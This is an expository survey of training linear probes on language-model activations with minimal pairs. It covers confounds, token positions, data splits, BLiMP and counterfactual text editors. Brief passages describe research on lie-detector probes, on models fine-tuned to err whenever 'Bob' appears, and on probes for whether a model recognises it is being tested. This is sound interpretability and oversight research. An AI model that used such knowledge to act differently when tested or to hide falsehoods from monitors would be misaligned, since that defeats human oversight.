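# Contrastive minimal pairs as training data for linear probes

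## Linear probes, confounds and minimal pairs

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from a language model's internal activations. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model holds about its input, and some hope to use them to detect when a model states a falsehood despite holding the right answer. Their weakness is that a probe can learn to sort its labelled training examples by any difference between the two classes, including differences that the person who collected the examples didn't intend. One remedy is to train on minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that ideally differ only in the property of interest.

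### Activations and where to read them

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it produces one vector for each token, called an activation, which is typically a list of several thousand numbers. A ten-token sentence in a forty-layer model yields four hundred activations, and anyone who fits a probe has to choose which ones to use.

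Most current language models process text from left to right, so an activation carries information only about its own token and the tokens before it, and only a position near the end can reflect a whole statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied simple true and false sentences in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They used the activation at the closing full stop, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. When they tried the last word instead, the most prominent variation sometimes came from the word itself, so that sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or not.

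### What a probe computes, and how to score it

For an activation $x$, a linear probe computes the score

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant $b$. It outputs "true" if the result is above zero and "false" if it is below. The vector of weights $w$ is a direction in activation space, and $b$ sets the threshold. Fitting the probe changes $w$ and $b$ but not the model. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which studied image classifiers, and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

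The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of examples that the probe labels correctly. Accuracy depends on the threshold, which may be wrong for new data even when the probe still ranks the examples well. Many papers therefore report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the classes well but gives false statements the higher scores, which usually indicates that it has learned some systematic feature of the statements.

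Either measure needs held-out data, meaning examples not used in fitting, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorize a few hundred training examples. But held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and share its peculiarities. A harder test is to introduce a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train the probe and the data it is applied to. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) identify two shifts that matter if probes are to supervise models that humans cannot check. The first is from easy questions to hard ones, since people can reliably label only the easy ones. The second is from contexts where the model answers truthfully to contexts where it does not. To create this second shift, they fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared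 in the prompt.

Even a high score on held-out data needs a baseline. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small, untrained image network, and its random layers alone cut the error in recognizing handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, collects the controls that researchers have since proposed. Hewitt and Liang, for example, shuffle the labels and refit the probe. If it still does well, it is memorizing. *Excess Separability* (2026) adds a control better suited to minimal pairs, which is the strongest classifier that one can build from the surface differences between the two sets of examples. Belinkov also points out that a successful probe shows that an activation contains information about a property, but does not show that the model uses that information to produce its output.

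### How a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

Suppose the true statements in a probe's training data are mostly about geography and the false ones mostly about medicine. Topic is then a confound, because it correlates with truth and the probe can do well by detecting topic instead.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an activation has only two entries. The first is +1 for geography and −1 for medicine. The second is +0.25 for a true statement and −0.25 for a false one, because this toy model assumes that topic affects activations more than truth does. Nine in ten true statements are about geography, and nine in ten false ones are about medicine. The average activation is (0.8, 0.25) for the true statements and (−0.8, −0.25) for the false ones. The difference, (1.6, 0.5), looks like a reasonable direction for a probe with its threshold at zero. This probe performs as follows:

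| Test statements | Accuracy | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same mix of topics as in training | 90% | 0.99 |
| Topics split evenly between true and false | 50% | 0.75 |
| Mix reversed (true statements mostly medical) | 10% | 0.19 |

Held-out data from the same source would show only the top row, so the confound would go unnoticed. The direction mixes truth with the confound, and the confound dominates. Because the direction's second entry does track truth, it still ranks every true statement above every false one among geography statements alone.

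A better method of fitting the probe could recover truth from these numbers, because one statement in ten breaks the pattern and there is no noise. If no training statement broke it, no method could separate truth from topic using the labels. This happens in real datasets. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined probes that supposedly detect whether a model registers that a prompt belongs to a test. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, so the tests in the training data are also the prompts that look like benchmarks. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained this way labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests. It gave the same label to 94.5% of user requests that another model had rewritten into benchmark format, and to none of the test items in conversational form. Devbunova had already matched the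 prompts for length, which removed length as a confound but not format.

When Devbunova retrained the probe on data in which both formats occurred with both labels, the error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. This is good evidence that the first probe had been responding to format. It is weaker evidence that the second probe detects "being a test", because it was tested on items from the same four sources as its training data, and those sources may differ in ways other than format. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) similarly reports that probes for language proficiency tend to pick up the language and topic of a learner's text, and that their performance drops by 37.9% outside the training distribution.

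Truth probes can also track a confound, including recent ones on large models. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) suspected that such probes track compliance, because chat models learn during training to be honest and to follow instructions at the same time. To separate the two, they wrote prompts that pose a sum and ask for the answer in square brackets, then give the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain factual statements scored an AUROC of 0.07. All but one of the other probes they took from earlier work also scored below chance, and the exception ranks wrong answers above correct ones on other tests.

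### The Lyon pair

The obvious cure for the geography-and-medicine problem is to balance the topics. That works for topic, but a person can only balance the confounds that come to mind. Minimal pairs go at it from the other end: start from one input and change as little as possible. Take

- The city of Lyon is in France.
- The city of Lyon is in Poland.

The template comes from Marks and Tegmark, whose dataset has one true and one false sentence for each city. Both sentences in a pair have the same city, topic, sentence frame and word count, and neither contains a negation. The two sentences about Lyon, for example, are identical up to the last word, so the model's representations are also identical up to that point. In the toy model above, this pairing would give the true and false statements the same average topic, so the first entry of the direction would drop to zero and only the truth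 entry would remain.

But the two sentences differ in more than truth, since one contains "France" and the other "Poland". Marks and Tegmark controlled for this across the dataset, though not within any single pair, by drawing the false countries about as often as they occur in the true sentences, so that "Poland" is wrong for Lyon and right for Kraków. The edit also makes the sentence less expected. Over their city sentences, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, so a probe that detected likely text would look like a truth probe. Inserting "not" into the sentences changed the correlation to −0.63, because the model still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Careful pairing of city sentences therefore doesn't remove the likelihood confound, but a second kind of sentence can expose it.

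### From phonology to probes

Minimal pairs are much older than language models. Linguists working out a language's sound system look for two words that differ in a single sound and have different meanings, such as English "pat" and "bat". Because the rest of each word is the same, the difference in meaning must come from that one sound.

The same reasoning applies to whole sentences. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and tests whether a language model assigns the higher probability to the grammatical member. Length and vocabulary also affect probability, so it is a fair proxy for grammaticality only when both are controlled. Pairing the sentences controls for much of this variation. The sentence generator sometimes produced odd content, such as people running around glaciers,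 but the oddity appeared in both members of a pair and so could not favour either.

Pairing makes the comparison within each pair fair, but it doesn't determine which words the pairs contain. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) notes that benchmarks of this type had largely ignored word frequency, and regenerates the BLiMP pairs with words of different rarity. Rare words made sentences less probable, but accuracy on the contrasts fell only modestly. It fell most clearly on contrasts that depend on knowledge about a particular word, such as which objects a verb can take.

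Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied the idea to testing text classifiers, building on earlier minimally contrasting examples by Levesque and others. They targeted systematic gaps in datasets, which are regularities that come from how people wrote the examples and that let a crude rule succeed. In one well-known dataset of sentence pairs for inference, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear where the first sentence implies the second, in either the training or the test data. Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits to test items so that the correct answer changed. For instance, replacing "once" with "before" in a sentence about an astronaut's career reverses the order of two events. A contrast set is a group of such edited items around one original, and a model counts as consistent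 on the set only if it gets every item right. Across ten datasets, models performed up to 25% worse on the contrast sets than on the original test items.

They cautioned that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". Failing one shows that a model has the boundary in the wrong place, but passing doesn't show that the boundary is right, because nobody can write every relevant edit. They also kept contrast sets out of training, since a model trained on such edits may find new shortcuts in them. Training text classifiers on edited examples, known as counterfactually augmented data, carries that risk, and so does training a probe on pairs.

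*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) brought contrast pairs to probes. Each pair takes a question with a clear answer, such as whether cats are mammals, and completes it once with "Yes" and once with "No", so that one completion is true and the other false. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search, uses these pairs to look for a truth direction without labels for which completion is true. Burns and colleagues pointed out that the completions differ in their final word as well as in their truth, so they had to deal with the difference in wording to find the difference in truth.

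Every pair in the following chapters has some version of this problem, so the central question is when a direction fitted to minimal pairs tracks the target property and when it tracks something else that the edit changed. The most obvious confound is the edited word itself. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) points out that if swapping one token flips the label, that token is by construction a cue to the label, and a classifier that merely counts words can separate the pairs it has seen. Subtler confounds persist in much larger and more natural datasets. One probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested was trained on 129,776 truthful and dishonest responses to identical prompts, so nothing in the prompt could reveal the label. When the model played a character with false beliefs, the probe separated true from false answers to the same prompt with an AUROC of 0.90,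 but it scored 0.03 on the square-bracket test.

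## Kinds of edit and what each leaves unchanged

The edit used to make a set of minimal pairs determines which confounds remain. Researchers who write pairs by hand or from a template, rather than with a language model, mostly use one of the five edits below. Slashes separate the two versions of each pair.

| Edit | Example | Stays fixed | Changes by design | Also changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
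| Swap an entity | The city of Toronto / Chicago is in Canada. | Sentence frame, country | Truth | The name, sometimes its number of tokens, the probability of "Canada" |
| Change one word | Sixty-one is larger / smaller than seventy-four. | Both numbers and their order | Truth | The comparing word, the probability of the text |
| Insert a negation | The city of Lyon is / is not in France. | All other words | Truth | Length, the position of every later token, the presence of "not", probability |
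| Append opposite answers | Are cats mammals? Yes / No | The whole question | Truth of the answer | The final token, probability |
| Break a rule of grammar | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla. | Subject, object, topic | Grammaticality | A word form, sometimes the number of tokens, probability |

The changes in the last column do the most harm when they are the same in every pair. Marks and Tegmark avoided this in their comparison sentences by using every ordered pair of 45 number words, which gives 1,980 sentences. The set contains both "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the reverse, so no single word predicts the label. But if someone makes false sentences only by inserting "not" into true ones, "not" predicts falsehood perfectly.

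The probability of the text is harder to balance, as the city sentences showed. It correlated even more strongly with truth in Marks and Tegmark's sentences about the meaning of Spanish words, at 0.95, and at −0.89 when the sentences contained "not". They also trained probes to tell whether text with no factual content ended in the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. Some of these probes accurately separated true from false in the Spanish-word sentences without "not", but did worse than chance on sets where truth and probability were negatively correlated.

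Some grammatical pairs keep the same words and change only their order, such as BLiMP's "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?" *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates for producing sentences with little structural variety and implausible meanings. Templates can also produce faulty pairs, so annotators for *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian counterpart, had to reject any pair that was implausible, contained two grammatical sentences or changed more than one unit.

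In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from existing text collections, rather than templates, and damaged each one by inserting, deleting or shuffling tokens at random. Insertions lengthen a sentence and deletions shorten it, so length doesn't consistently indicate one label. The drawback is that some labels are wrong. A language model classified 93.72% of a sample of the damaged sentences as ungrammatical, so about one in sixteen may still be grammatical.

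### Where to read the activation

The two members of a pair have identical activations at tokens before the edit, so a probe can learn nothing from those tokens. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to tell which of two replies to the same request a person had preferred. The replies came at the end of a conversation, and the software cut off everything after 384 tokens. In 615 of 8,000 test pairs, this unintentionally removed all the text in which the two members differed, so the probe gave both the same score. The evaluation counted each tie as an error, giving an accuracy of 56.5%. Giving ties half credit raised it to 60.6%.

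The opposite problem arises at the edited token. A model starts from a fixed vector for each token, so the two activations differ from the outset simply because the words differ. The clearest case is an appended answer, where activations taken at the last token come from "Yes" or "No" itself, unless a shared token such as a full stop follows.

A shared token after the edit starts from the same vector in both texts, so any difference between its two activations must come through attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Comparing activations at that token excludes the edited word's own starting vector, but attention can still carry the word's identity forward. When the edit comes before the text of interest, as with honest and deceptive system prompts, every token of that text is shared.

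Marks and Tegmark ran an experiment to choose which token position to probe. They gave a model a prompt containing "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether the statement was true. They then replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Replacements had an effect at the city name, at the end of the sentence (the last word and the full stop) and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The end of the sentence is the useful place for a truth probe, because the model has read the whole statement but hasn't yet turned it into an answer. But the result depends on the model and the template. In LLaMA-2-70B, the full stop played this role for city sentences but not for the Spanish ones.

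Averaging over all tokens dilutes a short edit in a long text and leaves in material that should cancel. Suppose the two members of a pair share a 100-token conversation and end in replies of 20 and 60 tokens. The shared part makes up 100/120 of the first average and 100/160 of the second. Subtracting the averages therefore leaves about a fifth of the shared conversation's mean activation (0.83 − 0.63), and the amount depends on the lengths of the replies. Kirin notes that this happened in the preference pairs.

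### Token alignment

Subtracting activations token by token requires the tokens at each position to play the same role in both texts. An edit can easily break this alignment by changing the number of tokens. A common country name may be one token and a rare one three, and some tokenizers split "disgusts" into "disgust" and "s". Every token after the edit then sits later in the longer text than its counterpart does in the shorter one.

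Discarding pairs with unequal token counts tends to favour common words, because tokenizers usually keep those whole. Another option is to count positions from the end, or to read activations only at a landmark such as the full stop. The compared tokens then play the same role in both sentences but can still be at different positions in the text, which models also represent. Inserting "not" shifts every later token by one place, always in the negated sentence. Adding a filler word to the other sentence ("is indeed in France") equalizes the lengths but introduces a second difference in wording.

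Activations before the edit should match exactly, so comparing them is an easy way to check that the two texts are aligned and that the model processed them in the same way. Even an error as small as a duplicated start-of-text marker can change the conclusion of a probing study, according to Yen (2026) in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*.

### Families and factorial designs

A pair shows whether a probe responds to one edit. Researchers write more than two versions to test whether it also ignores the edits it should. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) studied whether a language model that chooses between two routes through a small graph holds information about the route it doesn't take. Each graph yields a family of 16 texts, eight with one best action and eight with another. Within each group of eight, the versions differ by edits such as renaming states, swapping action letters,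 reordering rules or changing a branch. A probe for the best action should change its answer when that action changes, but not when only the rules are reordered.

Sion also built matched pairs of texts that kept the vectors describing two candidate states bit-for-bit identical across the pair but changed which state was correct. A decoder that receives only those vectors and the model's choice, which is also the same across the pair, must give the same answer for both texts. It can be right for at most one of them, which caps its accuracy at 50%. Sion's probe reached 52.1% over 141 families, which is not distinguishable from that cap (p = 0.18). The design can't show what information a probe above the cap uses, but it rules out that the probe uses only the vectors and the model's choice.

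A factorial design varies two properties independently, so that every combination occurs equally often. Crossing truth with negation gives four sentences about Lyon:

| | Affirmative | Negated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | Lyon is in France. | Lyon is not in Poland. |
| False | Lyon is in Poland. | Lyon is not in France. |

Now "not" occurs as often in true sentences as in false ones, and so does each country name. Let $h_{TA}$ be the mean activation of true affirmative sentences, $h_{FN}$ that of false negated ones, and so on. The average effect of truth is

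$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(h_{TA} - h_{FA}) + (h_{TN} - h_{FN})\big].$$

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model might represent how closely a city and a country are associated. This association is stronger in true affirmative sentences than in false ones, but weaker in true negated sentences than in false ones. Its contributions to the true-minus-false differences for affirmative and negated sentences therefore have opposite signs, and they cancel in the sum if they are equally large. If a feature tracks truth in both kinds of sentence, its contributions have the same sign and add up.

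Whether any difference remains after cancelling depends on the layer. In early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false sentences separated in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements, which suggests that the main difference there was something like association. The two directions were at right angles in intermediate layers and aligned in later ones. The result also depends on model size. True and false sentences separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

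Probes trained on both affirmative and negated city sentences were more accurate on other datasets. Most of that gain was on the negated Spanish sentences, so it may be mostly because the training data included "not". Adding "smaller" sentences to "larger" ones also helped, which is more telling because neither kind resembles most of the test sets.

### Splitting by pair, word and template

The two members of a pair are nearly identical but have opposite labels. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the test score no longer measures what the probe has learned about the property, and it can be too high or too low.

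Kirin's first version contained both errors. One probe took the difference $\Delta$ between two replies as input, and each pair supplied two rows, $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$, with opposite labels. Since $w \cdot (-\Delta) = -(w \cdot \Delta)$, a probe that has fitted one row automatically classifies the other correctly. The reported accuracy was 84.5%, but it fell to 61.5% when whole pairs were held out and the ends of the conversations were kept.

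The other probe scored each reply separately, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training set. The probe had learned features of particular conversations, so it tended to give a test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong. It scored 21.75%, far below chance, and Kirin had taken this as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies. When the data was split by pair, so that partners were always in the same set, the same kind of probe labelled 54.9% of replies correctly.

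Yen found the same pattern in pairs of passages that either agree with a known fact or replace the answer with another entity. At one layer, accuracy was 24.4% with a split by row and 56% with a split by pair. When a probe does much worse than guessing on held-out pairs, researchers should check the split before theorizing about the model.

Keeping both members of a pair on the same side of the train/test split isn't enough if the same wording recurs in different pairs. In the corpus behind *KinyaMed* (2026), the test set shared no complete text or template family with the training set, yet all 114,321 test rows used a phrase that also occurred in training and indicated the label. To avoid such overlap, *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) splits by word, including inflected forms, so "body" and "bodies" stay on the same side. This requires discarding items that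 combine a training word with a test word, which leaves less data.

Reusing a template can also leak information between training and test, since a probe tested on new cities in the old template may still detect only how closely city and country are associated. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) therefore uses separate templates for training and test when probing for demographic attributes.

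The two members of a pair are also not independent tests, so a decoder that guesses can get both right more than 25% of the time. If the correct answers are opposite and the decoder always gives opposite answers, it gets both right or both wrong, and so succeeds on half the pairs by chance. Sion found this in simulations and dropped a planned threshold of 25%.

### Decoding grammaticality from BLiMP

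He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Probing*, used BLiMP's pairs to study where in a model information about grammar appears. For each of the 67 sets, they fitted a logistic-regression probe to the last token's activation at every layer of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. They evaluated each probe by ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of a set, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating until every tenth had been tested. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cases detected and equals 1 for a perfect probe.

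Scores rose over roughly the first third of the layers and then declined slightly. As a measure of depth, He and colleagues used the first layer that reached 99% of a set's best score. That layer was about 14 for syntax, 16 for word forms and 20 for phenomena that involve both grammar and meaning. Sentences with deeper syntax trees for their length needed more layers (a correlation of 0.58).

These figures cover only 41 of the 67 sets. He and colleagues dropped the other 26 because a baseline probe on averaged GloVe vectors, which give each word one fixed vector and ignore word order, had an F1 above 0.9 on them. The probe could pick out the ungrammatical sentences from the words alone, as can happen when the grammatical sentences use "fewer than" and the ungrammatical ones "at most". Dropping those sets was right, but 0.9 is a lenient cut-off, and a set where the GloVe probe scored 0.85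 stayed in.

GloVe also did well on ellipsis, which is puzzling because the example pair has the same words in a different order, so the two averages should be identical. Tokenization might explain this, because a program that splits only at spaces treats "few." and "few" as different words.

The cross-validation also ran within each set, so training and test sentences came from the same generator. A follow-up, *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024), corrects the scores with a random baseline. This accounts for what the classifier can fit by itself, but not for the shared templates. Later work trains the probe on other data and keeps BLiMP for testing. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) takes its training sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. Wang and colleagues trained on randomly damaged text, which is even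 less like BLiMP, and their probes still beat the model's own sentence probabilities on BLiMP. That is better evidence of a general grammaticality signal than a high score within one set.

### From artificial pairs to ordinary text

Even a correctly split test on pairs may not predict what happens on ordinary text. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, showed this for English–German translation by testing hypotheses they had good reason to think were false. One was that translation systems constantly use the vague noun "Ding" ("thing"), and another was that they put the genitive after prepositions that need the dative. To test the first, Vamvas and Sennrich replaced a random noun in human translations with "Ding" and checked which version the system gave a higher probability. Both errors are very rare in actual machine translations.

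Small systems trained to imitate larger ones preferred the "Ding" version in 5.3% of pairs and the wrong genitive in 8.8%, which wrongly suggested that they make these errors. When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from machine translations instead, the figures fell to 1.3% and 0.4%. The systems still preferred a translation with a missing clause, an error they do make, in 13.7% of pairs.

This happens because a pair forces the system to choose between two sentences it might never produce. Vamvas and Sennrich measured how far the preferred member fell short of the system's own best translation in log-probability per token. For the small systems and the "Ding" pairs, the gap was 2.5 with human translations and 0.7 with machine ones. They recommend machine-generated text for studying what a system will write, and human-written pairs for testing robustness to unusual input.

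Their experiments concern output probabilities, so they bear on probes only by analogy. But probe scores also depend on whether the comparison stays within pairs. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on Dutch pairs, using a probe trained on English. Within pairs, the probe ranked the grammatical sentence higher 77% of the time, and the model's sentence probability did so 84% of the time. When they compared any grammatical sentence with any ungrammatical one, both methods did worse, and the probe outperformed probability, with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.62.

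Hai and Li measured the gap for probes that detect demographic attributes. On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", AUROC was close to 1.0. It was between 0.55 and 0.75 when only some of the texts mentioned the attribute. They derive the best AUROC that any probe can reach when a fraction $\alpha$ of texts carries a marker such as "he" or "she", assuming that unmarked texts contain no information about the label. If the marked texts separate perfectly, their formula reduces to

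$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2,$$

because the probe can only guess when neither of the two texts has a marker. Minimal pairs set $\alpha$ to 1. If three texts in ten carry a marker, the limit is 0.755, however clearly the model represents the difference between "he" and "she".

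## Automatic counterfactual editors and checks on their output

Templates produce tidy pairs with little variety, and rewriting ordinary text by hand takes four to five minutes per example, according to earlier work cited in *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021). A counterfactual editor is a program or language model that rewrites an existing text to change one property. It can turn thousands of reviews or news articles into pairs, but nobody has designed the individual edits, so someone has to check whether each one changed the right property and what else it changed. Manual rewrites need checking too, because they can strengthen spurious cues or add new ones, which *AutoCAD* (2022) attributes to a lack of diversity in annotators' edits.

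### MiCE: masking and refilling

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) describes an editor built to explain the decisions of text classifiers. Given a film review that a classifier labels positive, MiCE searches for a small change that makes the same classifier label it negative. A second model, T5, supplies the new words by filling gaps in the text.

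MiCE first trains T5 to restore masked words in a review, given the review's label. It uses the classifier's gradients to estimate how strongly each token affects the output, and masks between 20% and 55% of the tokens, starting with the most influential. The label goes in front of the masked text. To edit a new review, MiCE masks the influential tokens in the same way but puts the opposite label in front, so T5 tends to fill the gaps with words that fit that label.

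To keep the edit small, MiCE searches over masking percentages. It generates 15 candidates at each percentage and keeps the three texts to which the classifier gives the highest probability of the new label. If none of them flips the classifier, MiCE edits those three again, for up to three rounds. On film reviews, it flipped the classifier every time and changed 17.3% of the words on average. Leaving out the labels raised that to 36.9%. On multiple-choice reading questions, MiCE flipped the classifier 91.5% of the time and changed a third of the words.

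These flip rates measure how often the classifier's output changes, which can happen while the meaning stays the same. When MiCE changed the "7/10" at the end of an enthusiastic review to "4/10" and left the praise alone, the classifier switched to negative. In edits that changed at most 5% of a review, ratings were among the tokens MiCE replaced most often relative to their frequency. MiCE was built to reveal this kind of reliance on ratings, but a probe trained on such pairs would learn to read ratings too. Ross and colleagues warn that training on MiCE's edits could reinforce the biases that the edits expose.

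### Polyjuice and Tailor: steering the edit

Polyjuice edits sentences without a classifier. Wu and colleagues collected 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, labelled each pair with the kind of change, and trained GPT-2 to write the second sentence given the first sentence and the label. The eight labels, called control codes, include "negation", "quantifier", "insert" and "delete". With the code "negation", for example, "A dog is embraced by the woman" becomes "A dog is not embraced by the woman". Users can also put blanks where they want the change.

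When a training pair contained several changes, Wu and colleagues labelled it by the change that affected the meaning most. One of their negation examples turns "It is great for kids" into "It is not great for children", which also swaps a noun. A generator trained on such pairs will probably make extra changes too.

A control code also specifies the kind of edit but not its effect on the target property. Replacing "kids" with "no one" reverses the sentiment of "It is great for kids", while replacing "kids" with "adults" doesn't. People therefore have to label the output. When Wu and colleagues built test sets for three tasks, they discarded the edits that kept the original label, which made up 40% to 63% of the total, depending on the task.

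*Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives finer control by describing a sentence by its semantic roles, which specify who did what to whom, where and when. In "In the operation room, the doctor comforted the athlete", the doctor is the agent, the athlete is the patient and the operation room is the location. A parser identifies these roles, the user changes the code for one of them, and a version of T5 writes the new sentence. Changing the tense code turns "comforted" into "comforts". Swapping the contents of agent and patient gives "the athlete comforted the doctor", which is attractive for probing because both sentences in the pair contain exactly the same words.

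A generator with ordinary training may not follow this request, because doctors comforting athletes is more natural in an operating room. Ross, Wu and their co-authors therefore added 541,000 training examples in which the codes don't match the sentence, and penalized the model for producing that sentence. In a test with randomly changed codes, this raised the share of correct roles from 60.3% to 70.5%, and the share of spans with the requested content from 45.1% to 64.5%.

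Even the improved version fails often, and the percentages are rough because they come from running a role parser on the output. On 98 spans that Ross and colleagues inspected by hand, the parser-based check correlated at only 0.49 with the true answer, so the same parser would be a weak filter for choosing training pairs.

### Prompted language models

The simplest editor today is a general language model given an instruction. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, gave GPT-4o instructions such as "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change nothing else". They found the right wording by reading the output and adjusting the prompt. The model generally changed the sentiment, but it also made other changes, such as correcting typos in nearly every text.

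An edit can also fail by changing too little. In one of their examples, a reviewer gives a film "a 2 instead of a 1" and calls it "the worst movie". GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but kept the rating, so the edited review contradicts itself. Whether it counts as positive depends on whether the target property is the reviewer's opinion or the tone of the closing words.

Language models can also write both members of a pair from scratch. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, used such pairs for 17 concepts, such as sarcasm and urgency, to study how directions change from layer to layer. Fourteen models from five companies wrote paragraph-length passages on the same topic, with and without the concept. A pair entered the dataset only if every model that contributed to it agreed on the labels.

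Even so, only 119 of 180 sampled pairs were clean when 31 people rated them. Three concepts did notably worse than the rest. For moral valence, none of the ten sampled pairs passed, because the passages that should have been morally neutral described bad conduct. The models' pairs consistently contrasted good with bad, but the intended contrast was between the presence and absence of a moral judgement. Agreement among the models that wrote the pairs is weak evidence that the pairs are right, since the models may all make the same mistake in interpreting the instruction.

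### CEBaB, a human standard

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) measured what careful human editors can achieve, using restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 reviews, each time trying to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned while holding everything else constant. In a simplified example where the goal is to make the food negative, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter".

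The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five crowdworkers labelled each text on all four aspects, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the goal. This is a high standard for an automatic editor, and unlike MiCE's flip rate, it is based on human judgement of the finished text.

CEBaB's labels for all four aspects also show whether an edit to one aspect changed the other three. Abraham and colleagues define an edit pair as two versions of the same review whose labels differ in exactly one aspect. In 3,841 of CEBaB's edit pairs, that aspect switches between positive and negative, and 1,145 of these pairs concern noise. The labels don't cover length, spelling or style, so the pairs may still differ in those.

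Even a perfect edit can introduce a confound, because changing the target property can also change properties that depend on it. Changing a restaurant review's opinion of the food from negative to positive raised the overall rating by 1.84 stars on average, and the same change for noise raised it by 0.72. A probe trained on the food pairs could therefore detect overall sentiment instead of opinions about food. A better editor would not fix this, but pairs that edit other aspects can reveal it, since a food probe should give the same score to two reviews that differ only in their opinion of the service.

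### Confirming that the property changed

The most important check is whether the target property flipped. A person or model that played no part in making the edit has to judge this. Using the classifier that guided MiCE would be circular, as the review with the changed rating shows.

Raters also need to be asked the right question. A rater asked which of two passages is more moral would pass nearly all of Henry's good-and-bad pairs, but would reject them if asked whether the second passage is free of moral judgement. Measuring how well a probe separates the two classes won't catch the mistake either, because, as Henry points out, a probe separates opposites perfectly.

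### Edit distance

Edit distance is the fewest words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. Dividing it by the number of words in the original makes it comparable between texts of different lengths. Changing "France" to "Poland" in "The city of Lyon is in France" gives 1/7, or 0.14. A high value is a sign that the editor has rewritten the whole text instead of changing one property.

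But a small distance doesn't make a pair good. Changing "7/10" to "4/10" is a tiny edit that leaves the opinion intact. The human edits in CEBaB nearly always made the intended change, yet their distances clustered around 0.28 and 0.77. Changing an opinion in ordinary prose often requires editing several sentences. Always choosing the smallest edit would also favour pairs in which a single word reveals the label.

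It also matters which words are edited. On 76 film reviews, MiCE and human editors changed similar shares of the words (17.9% and 14.9%), but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the humans changed. *Tailor* uses a more informative measure, which compares the phrases that the requested edit should change with those that did change, and scored 64.3 out of 100 on it.

### Fluency

An edit can leave a text ungrammatical or strange, and a probe can then learn to detect strangeness. Some faults are easy to find with a text search. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) used Polyjuice, found leftover placeholders such as "BLANK" and "EMPTY" in some outputs, and deleted them.

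To detect subtler faults, MiCE's evaluation hides each word in turn and measures how badly a language model predicts it. The score is the average loss on the edited text divided by the loss on the original, so 1.0 means the two are equally predictable. On the 76 reviews, human edits scored 1.01 and MiCE's edits 0.949, so the machine edits were slightly more predictable than the originals. Most people would count that as good writing, but if all the originals are positive and all the edits negative, the difference becomes a confound for a probe, as text probability did in the city sentences.

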